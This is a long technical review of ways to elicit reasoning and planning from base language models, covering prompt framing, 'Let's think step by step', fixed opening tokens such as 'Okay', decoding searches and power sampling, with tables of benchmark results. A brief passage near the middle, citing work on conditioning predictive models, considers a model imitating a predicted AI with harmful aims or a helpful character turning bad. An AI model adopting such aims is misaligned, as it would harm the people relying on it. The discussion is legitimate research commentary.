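The contents list includes a section on consequences and another on what to do, so the model doesn't have to bring up either subject unprompted. The most common failure is that the model writes filler, such as saying that the council will monitor the situation and work closely with partners. Many real reports say this, so it is a plausible continuation even though it is useless as a plan. Asking in the prompt for a name, a time and a place beside each step makes such filler harder to write.

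Most reports also end with "Next steps", so they stop before anyone carries out the plan. A ship's log, an expedition diary or an incident record with dated entries would work better for showing follow-through, because Wednesday's plan is normally followed by an entry for Thursday. This suggestion comes from the formula and would be easy to test with the four-step scale.

*The author ran medical supply for the mountain districts for nineteen years. In this chapter she explains how she decides, in the first hour after a road closes, what will run out first.*

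A prompt can present the text as the work of a competent author. This can fail when the model imitates an expert's voice without the expertise, producing anecdotes, confidence and advice to stay calm. There is better evidence for a related technique, naming a source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with each document's web address in front of it, leaving the addresses out for the last tenth of training. They then put an address in front of test questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. With 1,000 questions per test, the drop with 4chan's address could be chance, but the gain with Fact Monster's probably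 isn't.

Adding a web address to the prompt barely raised an ordinary model's test scores. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each of ten tests. The average score rose from 55.7% to 55.8% for a model trained in the standard way, and from 56.7% to 57.2% for one trained with addresses. The ordinary model's small gain makes sense if addresses rarely appeared next to documents in its training text. Authors' names and short biographies often do appear next to their writing, so they may work better on an ordinary base model, though this experiment did not include them. Wikipedia's address did lead both models to write less toxic text.

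### "Let's think step by step"

*The bridge at Orrin went in the night. How will the village get its insulin on Thursday? Let's think step by step.*

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) made the sentence "Let's think step by step" famous. Its method uses two prompts. The first ends with that sentence, and the model writes out its reasoning. The second repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model supplies a number. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

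That result came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The experiments included 17 models, 11 of which were base models. In the appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, the base models' results are much weaker, except for the largest model's. GSM8K is a harder set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Type | Test | Without the sentence | With it |
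|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | base | MultiArith | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | base | MultiArith | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| OPT, 13 billion | base | MultiArith | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | base | MultiArith | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | base | GSM8K | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | base | GSM8K | 7.0% | 10.5% |
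| PaLM, 540 billion | base | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

The sentence worked on base models in 2022, but only on very large ones. The largest GPT-3 improved greatly, to 44.3%, when the prompt contained eight problems with their reasoning written out, and the sentence alone gave 38% of that improvement. For text-davinci-002, which reached 93.0% with the eight examples, the sentence alone gave 81% of the improvement. A base model gets more from a demonstration than from an instruction, which works best on a model trained to follow instructions. For PaLM 540B, the sentence gave about 69% of the improvement on GSM8K, so size seems to close some of the gap between base models and instruction-trained ones.

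"Think step by step" works only because of the text that appears around it in the training data. Wang and colleagues showed this by editing a model's training data so that "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well. Kojima and colleagues had already found that the wording matters a great deal, at least for text-davinci-002, whose accuracy on MultiArith ranged from 9.3% to 78.7% across 16 phrases. "First," gave 77.3%, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as no phrase at all.

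The tuned model's typical mistake is to keep calculating after it has reached the answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly worked out that the ride cost him 81 dollars, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had spent on all his tickets and answered 36. Sometimes the model only rephrased the question. Either failure could spoil a plan for Orrin. For example, a needless sixth step might send Tomas's boat back before the driver arrives.

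### One model, four formats

More recent base models respond to framing less predictably. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same mathematics problems to two Qwen2.5-Math base models in four formats. The first, which the company DeepSeek had used to train its R1-Zero model, described a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The second was Qwen's own chat format with an instruction to reason step by step. The third included four worked examples, and the fourth was the question alone. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

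| Format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 conversation | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen chat format | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model scored 38% with one format and 0% with another, though a score of 0% could reflect either wrong answers or answers that the scoring program could not find. The bare question scored highest, the reverse of what the early GPT-3 failures would suggest. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training included question-and-answer data from chat models, and suspect that its developers joined each question directly to its answer. If so, a bare question is already a strong cue for a solution, and adding anything around it makes the text less familiar to the model.

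Llama and DeepSeek base models did the opposite. Liu and colleagues gave them 500 problems and had another model judge whether each response answered the problem or merely continued its text. All of them answered more often with the R1 conversation. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

Chat formats are particularly risky. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that Qwen's official chat format sharply reduced the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 base models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) got gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with chat-formatted prompts, so it switched to a plain "Answer the following question". A model can interpret a chat format's special markers only if it has seen them in training, as some recent base models have.

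A user with a new base model should therefore try several frames, including the bare question, on a few dozen newly written problems and report the results for all of them. Reporting only the best result makes it hard to interpret, for the same reason that hand-picked transcripts are.

### Only as good as the supposed author

Even with a perfect frame, a base model only writes what would plausibly follow the prompt, which may not be a good plan. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of a prompt that calls for a lot of paperclips. The model will write about somebody going to a shop and buying a lot of them, because it ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve the goal.

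*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation, and the completion as a prediction of what else would be on the page if that observation were real. If nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a certain level, a model that predicts present-day text will predict a failed attempt, even if it could do better. The mixture formula gives the same limit. If a frame only changes the odds between fixed types of document, the result is a weighted average over those types. When the best type contains a workable plan 30% of the time, no combination of cues can raise the chance above 30%.

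The persona selection model, set out by Marks and colleagues, holds that pre-training teaches a language model to portray many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model has no such default, so the prompt has to determine which character writes the text. Marks and colleagues also observe that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because high-quality code is not always the most probable continuation.

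They also discuss what to conclude when a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. A bad plan is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may be portraying a poor planner or may be unable to plan any better. Changing the frame helps to tell which. If Ilse's plan improves when the text becomes a supply officer's report, the earlier plan was weak partly because of how the model was portraying her. If the plan stays bad under every frame, it is more likely that the model can't do better.

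Fiction poses its own problem because plots usually depend on things going wrong. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model is continuing a story in which the helpful character will turn bad, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*, even though the character does not intend to. Novelists also often make a plan fail if the characters have explained it beforehand, since otherwise the reader would hear everything twice. If Ilse explains her plan to row across the river, a continuation in which the river sweeps the boat away may make a better story than one in which she crosses easily. This could explain some of the missing follow-through in the 2023 transcripts, though loops and lost threads explain more of it.

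A better frame can lead the model to imitate a more capable author. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, a tuned model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that, unfortunately, there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution. They had less success with the base model davinci, which at temperature zero mostly repeated itself or produced memorised text, but it also seemed to predict that no real solution would follow the plain title.

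This is weak support because the second completion introduces a solution but never gives one, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model made its best attempt. Gao and colleagues' six-point gain from using Fact Monster's web address is firmer evidence that the supposed source can affect the quality of an answer, but they tested a specially trained model on a multiple-choice quiz.

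Hubinger and colleagues also suggest surrounding the document with evidence that it is genuine. A textbook that claims to settle the field could be an April Fools' joke, so the prompt might include a different date, technical reviews and news coverage. For Orrin, the prompt could be a review written a month later, in which the writer reports that nobody missed a dose and explains how the village managed it. Such a review has to describe a plan that supposedly worked. The model can still invent a bad plan and report that it succeeded, so a reader would have to check whether the boat, the driver and the times fit together.

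The better the work a prompt calls for, the more likely it becomes that the supposed author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess would have implied exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly implied a computer. They consider it dangerous for the model to imitate such an AI, because the AI might have harmful aims. A milder problem for people who use a base model to avoid the style of tuned ones is that a prompt for an outstanding plan may get one in an assistant's voice, since recent web text contains a lot of writing by AI assistants.

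## Fixing the first words of the completion

A user can also write the first words of the completion, as in the earlier dialogue prompt that ended with Ilse's words "Well, to begin with,". This opening cue is one or a few tokens long, and the model continues freely from there. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single word can determine whether the model works through a problem or goes straight to an answer.

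### Trying ten first tokens

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for reasoning in base models without asking for it. They put each question in the plain "Q:" and "A:" format. Their method has four steps:

1. List the ten most likely first tokens of the answer.
2. Continue from each one by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token every time.
3. Find the final answer in each of the ten completions, such as the last number.
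4. Keep the completion whose final answer the model wrote with the most confidence.

Confidence here means the gap between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)]

In one question, Kylar buys 16 glasses. A glass costs 5 dollars, but every second one costs only 60% of that price. With greedy decoding, Google's base model PaLM-2 Large answered 60 dollars, with a gap of 0.029. Starting with the tenth most likely first token led to a completion that began "We can calculate", worked out the discount and reached the correct answer, 64 dollars, with a gap of 0.994.

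| Base model | Test | Greedy decoding | Most confident of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Was a celebrity born in an even or odd year? | 35.0% | 66.0% |
| PaLM-2 Large | GSM8K | 34.8% | 63.2% |

Picking the right completion mattered as much as branching. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when Wang and Zhou picked the most probable of the ten completions, and 72% when they picked the one whose answer had the highest confidence. Of the completions picked by answer confidence, 88% contained worked reasoning. Voting over ten ordinary random samples scored only 40.6% on the full test, because the first token usually began a bare answer.

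A step-by-step instruction in the prompt still worked better for the larger model. With the instruction and a single completion, PaLM-2 Large reached 75.1%, but Mistral-7B reached only 17.5%. Combining the instruction with the ten branches, and adding up the confidence behind each answer, raised PaLM-2 Large to 87.0% and Mistral-7B to 48.4%.

The gains shrank as problems got longer. When PaLM-2 Large was asked whether a coin was still heads up after two people had each flipped it or left it alone, its accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With four people, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, and the model often failed to track which side was up. Wang and Zhou found that it began to have difficulty when a solution took three or more steps, and Ilse needs more than three to get the insulin across the river.

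The method also needs a short final answer whose confidence it can measure. In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, such as what three American presidents had in common. Their version has the model complete "So the answer is:", groups answers with similar meanings, and adds up the confidence in each group. They also noticed that the highest-ranked first tokens often lead to near-copies of one wrong answer, so they branch from ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 36.3% with the original method to 41.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 21.9% to 18.0% for Mistral-7B. The method is still a poor fit for plans, because a plan's quality depends on how its steps work together and no single phrase in it is the answer.

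### One opening for every problem

Wang and colleagues, a different team, asked whether one opening could work for every problem. If x is the prompt, c the opening and y the rest of the completion, then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The probability that a model writes the opening c and then y is the probability that it begins with c times the probability that it continues with y after c. Fixing the opening as c sets the first probability to 1 without changing the second or the model's weights.

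Wang and colleagues first counted the different ways the base model Olmo-3-7B began 2,000 ordinary completions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The prompt ended without a full stop, so most completions started by adding one.

| Start of the completion | Share of completions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a new line | 56% | 24.8% |
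| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

Weighting each accuracy by its share gives the overall score, 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 = 41.5%. If every completion started with a blank line, the score might rise to about 72%, unless the model tends to start that way on easier problems. Forcing the blank line on every problem raised the score to 76.6%, so easier problems alone don't explain the higher accuracy. After a blank line, the model's next word was nearly always "Okay".

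The team then built a search that finds good openings without using the correct answers. Its first stage is a beam search, which extends candidate openings one token at a time and keeps the 40 most probable at each step. The search stops at two tokens and keeps the 20 openings with the highest average probability over 100 training problems. In the second stage, the model writes 16 completions for each opening on each of 30 training problems. For each problem, the search measures how much the final answers disagree, using their entropy:

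H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 completions that give answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers, H is 1 bit. The search discards openings that too often lead to no answer and picks the remaining opening with the lowest average H.

For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". It averaged 0.44 bits, against 1.46 with no fixed opening. To check the choice, Wang and colleagues tried 500 openings on MATH-500, and the chosen one ranked eighth in accuracy, 1.1 percentage points below the best. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the opening with the most agreement was the end-of-text token, and with it the model solved 0.3% of the problems.

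The search selected "Alright," for Qwen3-14B. The table compares each base model with its RL-trained counterpart. AMC 23 has 40 contest problems, AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With "Okay" | RL-trained | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With "Alright," | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
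| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

On MATH-500, starting the completion with two fixed tokens raised both models' scores as much as reinforcement learning did. But Olmo's RL-trained counterpart stayed well ahead on the contest problems, and "Alright," made Qwen3-14B slightly worse at code. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that "Alright" raised the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems only from 10.0% to 13.2%.

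Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 tries (pass@16) without the cue and 95.4% with it. Here the cue mostly made an existing ability dependable. On AIME 2024, though, it raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, so it also led to solutions that 16 ordinary tries usually missed.

Reinforcement learning seems to work partly by making the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. They also had one model write the opening and another continue it. Olmo's base model scored 77.7% when continuing the RL-trained model's openings, while the RL-trained model scored 43.7% when continuing the base model's openings, hardly better than the base model alone. For this pair and this test, nearly all the gain from reinforcement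 learning depended on how the completion began. Wang and colleagues caution that training pipelines with several stages before reinforcement learning may add abilities that no cue can bring out.

Whether the RL-trained model starts well can also depend on the prompt. The RL-trained version of Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt from its training and 54.3% with a different prompt. Adding the "Okay" opening to the second prompt raised its score to 92.4%.

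A cued score is much better evidence about the model than a transcript from Loom, because the person contributes less information to it. Choosing one opening out of 20 adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, and the same opening is then used for every problem. In the branching example, a person could add up to 23 bits to a single story.

### Ruling out length

With Olmo-3-7B, completions that begin with "Okay" average 6,700 tokens, compared with 4,800 without a cue. A longer completion gives the model more room to work through a problem, so perhaps any opening that kept it writing would work.

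Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced completions about twice as long as "Okay" did but led to lower accuracy than no cue. Ten openings made with randomly chosen tokens all lengthened the completions, but accuracy ranged from 27.0% to 47.1%. The team also graded only the first part of each completion, up to a token limit that was the same for every opening. "Okay" had the highest accuracy at every limit of 1,000 tokens or more, and it matched the RL-trained model's accuracy with about half the tokens.

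Using the extra tokens to sample more completions was a poor substitute for the cue. Without a cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine completions to match one completion that began with "Okay", which took 6.7 times as many tokens. Across four models, this ratio of tokens ranged from 3.6 to 12.

The opening word can change the length of a model's reasoning with little effect on its accuracy. In one comparison in *Beyond the Opening* (2026), replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "First" cut the reasoning that followed from 2,759 tokens to 2,086 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.7%.

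Explicit advice didn't explain the gain either. An automatic prompt optimiser that received feedback on whether each answer was right produced the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully." With that opening, Olmo-3-7B scored 67.0% on MATH-500, eleven points below its score with "Okay". An "Okay" opening also helped when the prompt included four worked examples, raising the model's score from 38.8% to 67.5%.

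### Chicken, and duck duck goose

"Okay" contains no information about how to solve a problem, so its effect must come from what followed it in the training data. Olmo's developers publish its training data. The mid-training data includes synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other AI models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay".

That is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues edited the data and trained the model again. Starting from Olmo-3-7B just before mid-training, they ran a 10-billion-token mid-training stage three times, with the documents in the same order each time. The first version used the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the third, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when each word follows a full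 stop and a blank line.

| Opening word | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also used to introduce questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

With the original data, a model that was asked to factor an expression and had to start its answer with "Chicken" made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird". In the third version, starting with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the original one.

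The scores are low because the runs were short. When the team repeated the "chicken" edit over the full 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9% and "Okay" 75.1%. The edits also worked on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another developer. The effect of "Chicken" on that model grew with the share of reasoning traces in the data. The edit raised accuracy from 1.1% to 11.7% with 0.55% traces, and from 1.4% to 25.8% with 10% traces.

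The edited models also did better with no cue, and Wang and colleagues have not established why. This could explain at most a little of the gain from "Chicken", since results with "Okay" improved by only six points after the same edit.

The table also shows that a word doesn't have to appear often at the start of traces to work. "Hmm" opened 13 of nearly 149,000 traces, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay". "Okay" also still worked in the second version, where the word never appeared in mid-training. It already helped Olmo-3-7B before mid-training, presumably because people in ordinary web text also say "okay" or "hmm" and then think aloud. Mid-training made the advantage larger.

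For another run, the team similarly replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training data. This raised accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" from 6.4% to 16.5%, while "Think step by step" scored 14.9% in the edited model. Both instructions were much less effective than starting the completion with a fixed "Okay", which gave 31.9% even with the original data.

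### Base models from 2023 and 2026

These experiments make it harder to compare new base models with old ones. If Olmo-3-7B wrote a careful plan for Chakrabarti's Trurl and Klapaucius, it could be drawing on the many worked solutions in its training data, in which an AI model considers a problem, tries an approach and checks it. Some of those solutions came from QwQ and Gemini, which are tuned models. So when a 2026 base model matches its RL-trained counterpart, some of its skill may come from reinforcement learning that other developers applied to the models whose outputs it was trained on.

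OpenAI has not published the training data for code-davinci-002, but long synthetic reasoning traces were rare when it was made. Wang and Zhou's results with PaLM-2 and Mistral models from 2023 suggest that base models of that time could already write short worked solutions, though they seldom did so by default. The results are weaker evidence about the long, self-checking solutions that "Okay" brings out in Olmo.

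Other recent models respond differently. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. With the plain prompt, 94% of its completions contained no answer that the grading program could find. It solved 18.7% of the problems with four worked examples, and every opening they tried lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, scored 63.3% with no cue and gained only two or three points from the best openings. Both results fit the idea that a cue works only if the training data links it to reasoning that the model wouldn't otherwise start. But results from two models can't rule out other explanations, such as differences in general ability.

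For a fairer comparison with 2023, a researcher could use the Olmo-3-7B checkpoint from the end of ordinary pre-training, before mid-training on the synthetic traces. Running the same prompts on the finished base model would then show how much mid-training added.

### Cues for plans and stories

Wang and colleagues tested reasoning only on mathematics and code. Openings also affect other behaviour, including which requests Olmo-3-7B refuses, so they could plausibly affect planning too. The closest evidence on planning is a count of phrases in the MATH-500 completions.

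The team searched for planning phrases such as "I need to" and "let's start". At least one appeared in 65% of Olmo-3-7B's completions without a cue, and in about 99% of those that began with "Okay". These phrases are a poor measure of planning. When completions began with the heading "Problem", 82% contained one, but only 6.3% reached the right answer. In one example, the model restated the task, explained its approach and listed three sensible steps, starting with calculating g(16), but stopped without calculating anything. On the four-step scale, this is planning without follow-through, a weakness that also appeared in the fiction in the 2023 transcripts.

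Another check tried "Okay" in everyday prose. After "Dinner was almost ready. Okay", the version of Olmo-3-7B trained on the original data continued with a character who was going to fetch the salad dressing. After "The recipe is simple.", a blank line and "Okay", it wrote "let's see. The user wants to make a simple recipe." The blank line and "Okay" had made the model switch from a cookery text to an AI assistant's private notes. The same cue after the opening of Ilse's story might well produce a plan, but it would probably be an assistant's plan for a user who wants a story about a bridge. A safer cue for fiction would be something Ilse might say or think, such as "First she would need".

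The search for openings would also have to change. It rewards openings whose completions agree, which makes sense when a problem has one right answer. But sixteen good plans for getting insulin to Orrin might use a boat, a rope, a helicopter or a longer road, and an opening that always led to the boat would score highest even if the plans were dull. A search for planning cues could keep the first stage, which proposes likely openings, and have readers score the completions on the four-step scale. Testing 20 openings with five completions for each of ten stories would produce 1,000 texts, which is manageable if each text is short.

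A cue at the start might do little to keep the model following through many paragraphs later, and adding another partway through may not help. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo-3-7B's solutions. Accuracy was 38% without the insertion. Inserting the word in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy to between 69% and 71%, but inserting it anywhere from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. By then the text had usually settled into one kind of document, and one word wasn't enough to change it.

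## Sampling whole completions by their likelihood

Researchers have also used sharpening, which keeps the prompt and opening words the same but changes the sampling so that completions the model already gives a high probability come up more often. Sharpening needs no second model, answer key or person choosing among drafts, so any ability it brings out must come from the base model.

### Tokens or whole completions

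The simplest way to sharpen is to lower the temperature, but that is short-sighted. It makes likely tokens more dominant at each position separately, whatever would have to follow them. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the whole completion instead. Their target is the power distribution:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

The sum runs over every possible completion x′, and the exponent α is greater than 1. If one completion is twice as likely as another, α = 2 makes it four times as likely and α = 4 makes it sixteen times as likely. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α applies the same exponent to the probability of each single token.

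Suppose a model can write only four completions, each two tokens long. The completion ab has a probability of 0.40, and ba, bb and bc have 0.20 each. With α = 2, the three ways of sampling treat the first token very differently:

| Sampling | Weight of starting with a | Weight of starting with b | Chance of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 40% |
| Low temperature | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 | 31% |
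| Power distribution | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12 | 57% |

Low temperature adds up the probabilities of the b completions and then squares the total, while the power distribution squares each completion's probability before adding. Low temperature therefore makes a less likely, even though a leads to the most likely completion. With α = 4, the gap widens to 16% against 84%.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the two methods differ by exactly one factor. To get the power distribution's weight for a token, multiply its low-temperature weight by

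ζ(token) = Σ p(rest of the completion | token)^α

In the example, ζ is 1 for a, because only one continuation is possible, and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for b. Multiplying 0.36 by 1/3 gives the 0.12 in the table. ζ is high when the rest of the text is predictable and low when many continuations are plausible.

Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning because a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. A token can look good on average but leave the model with only unlikely continuations.

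### Rewriting from a random point

No program can add up p(x)^α over every possible completion. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that only has to compare two completions at a time. Their version works like this:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the completion so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
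3. Accept the new version with probability A, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1, until the completion ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

If x is the old version and x′ the new one, then

A = min{1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)]}

Here q(x′ | x) is the chance of drafting x′ when the current text is x. The sum over all completions is the same for both versions, so it cancels. The second ratio corrects for the bias that low-temperature drafting introduces.

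In the example with α = 2, suppose the current text is ba and the program rewrites it from the first token as ab. The first ratio is 0.16/0.04 = 4. Low-temperature drafting produces ba 23% of the time and ab 31% of the time, so the second ratio is 0.75. The product is 3, so the program always accepts the rewrite. For a rewrite from ab to ba, the product is 1/3, so the program accepts one time in three. After enough steps, how often the program holds each completion would match its probability under the power distribution.

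Rewriting makes the algorithm generate, on average, N × T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T the length of the completion and B the block size. Karan and Du's completions on MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, so with N = 10 and B = 192 the formula gives about 8.8 times as many. The multiple grows with length, and would reach 40 for a story that filled all 3,072 tokens.

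Karan and Du used α = 4 for the results below. GPQA is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The RL counterparts were trained on mathematics problems.

| Base model | Test | Plain | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
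| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beats it on code, which the reinforcement learning didn't cover. But most of the improvement comes from low temperature, which needs no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. The two models also have identical scores with plain sampling on HumanEval and on GPQA, which may be a copying error, so it is safer to compare power sampling with low temperature than with plain sampling.

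Power sampling also keeps more variety than reinforcement learning does. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than the RL-trained model's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at high k. Ji and colleagues measured how often eight answers to the same problem repeated one another, and found a rate of 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their own form of power sampling and 83.3% after reinforcement learning.

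### Faster versions

Ji and colleagues avoid the rewriting by estimating ζ directly. Their program takes the eight most promising ways to continue, samples eight short continuations of each, and uses the likelihood of those continuations to choose among the eight. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and the score was slightly higher, at 75.8%. The speed-up was smaller in other tests, as low as about two and a half times for one model on GPQA.

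Another variant, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), uses the model's uncertainty at each position, instead of chance, to choose where to rewrite. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) run several copies of the process with different exponents and let them exchange texts. The copies with low exponents produce more varied solutions, while those with high exponents refine the most likely ones.

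Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found a flaw in Karan and Du's program. If a rewrite ends early, later rewrites can only go as far as the new ending, so a completion can get shorter but never longer. Theodoropoulos and colleagues' program always allows rewriting up to the full length. The flaw can't have been the main influence on length on MATH-500, because power sampling's completions were longer on average than plain sampling's, which averaged 600 tokens. It could matter more for a story, which can end almost anywhere.

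### Keeping the likeliest draft

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these methods don't sample from the power distribution or anything close to it, although the theory behind them assumes they do. As α rises, Karan and Du's algorithm turns into simple hill climbing, accepting almost any version that is likelier than the last and then getting stuck.

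They found a different problem in Power-SMC, a faster sampler that extends many partial completions in parallel and regularly replaces the low-weighted ones with copies of the others. When it started with 64 partial completions, about eight of them carried nearly all the weight within 64 tokens. By the end, all the completions descended from only six distinct beginnings.

If these programs mostly find likely text, then generating N completions and keeping the most likely one should work about as well, and it is much simpler. Talwar and colleagues tried this Best-of-N method on Qwen2.5-7B, sampling drafts at a temperature of 0.25. In one version, the program developed 16 drafts together, and every 64 tokens it kept the four most likely drafts and copied them.

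| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |
| Best-of-N by total likelihood | 62.6% | 32.2% |
| Best-of-N by average likelihood per token | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Best-of-N, copying the likeliest partial drafts | 70.0% | 29.7% |

On MATH-500, copying partial drafts recovered 6.9 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low temperature. Picking completions by average likelihood recovered 4.1 points, and picking by total likelihood, the quantity the power distribution sharpens, recovered none. Ji and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the most likely of 32 completions scored 68.4%, just below low temperature at 69.0%. Talwar and colleagues did not compare accuracy with Karan and Du's own sampler, so their case against it rests only on how it behaves.

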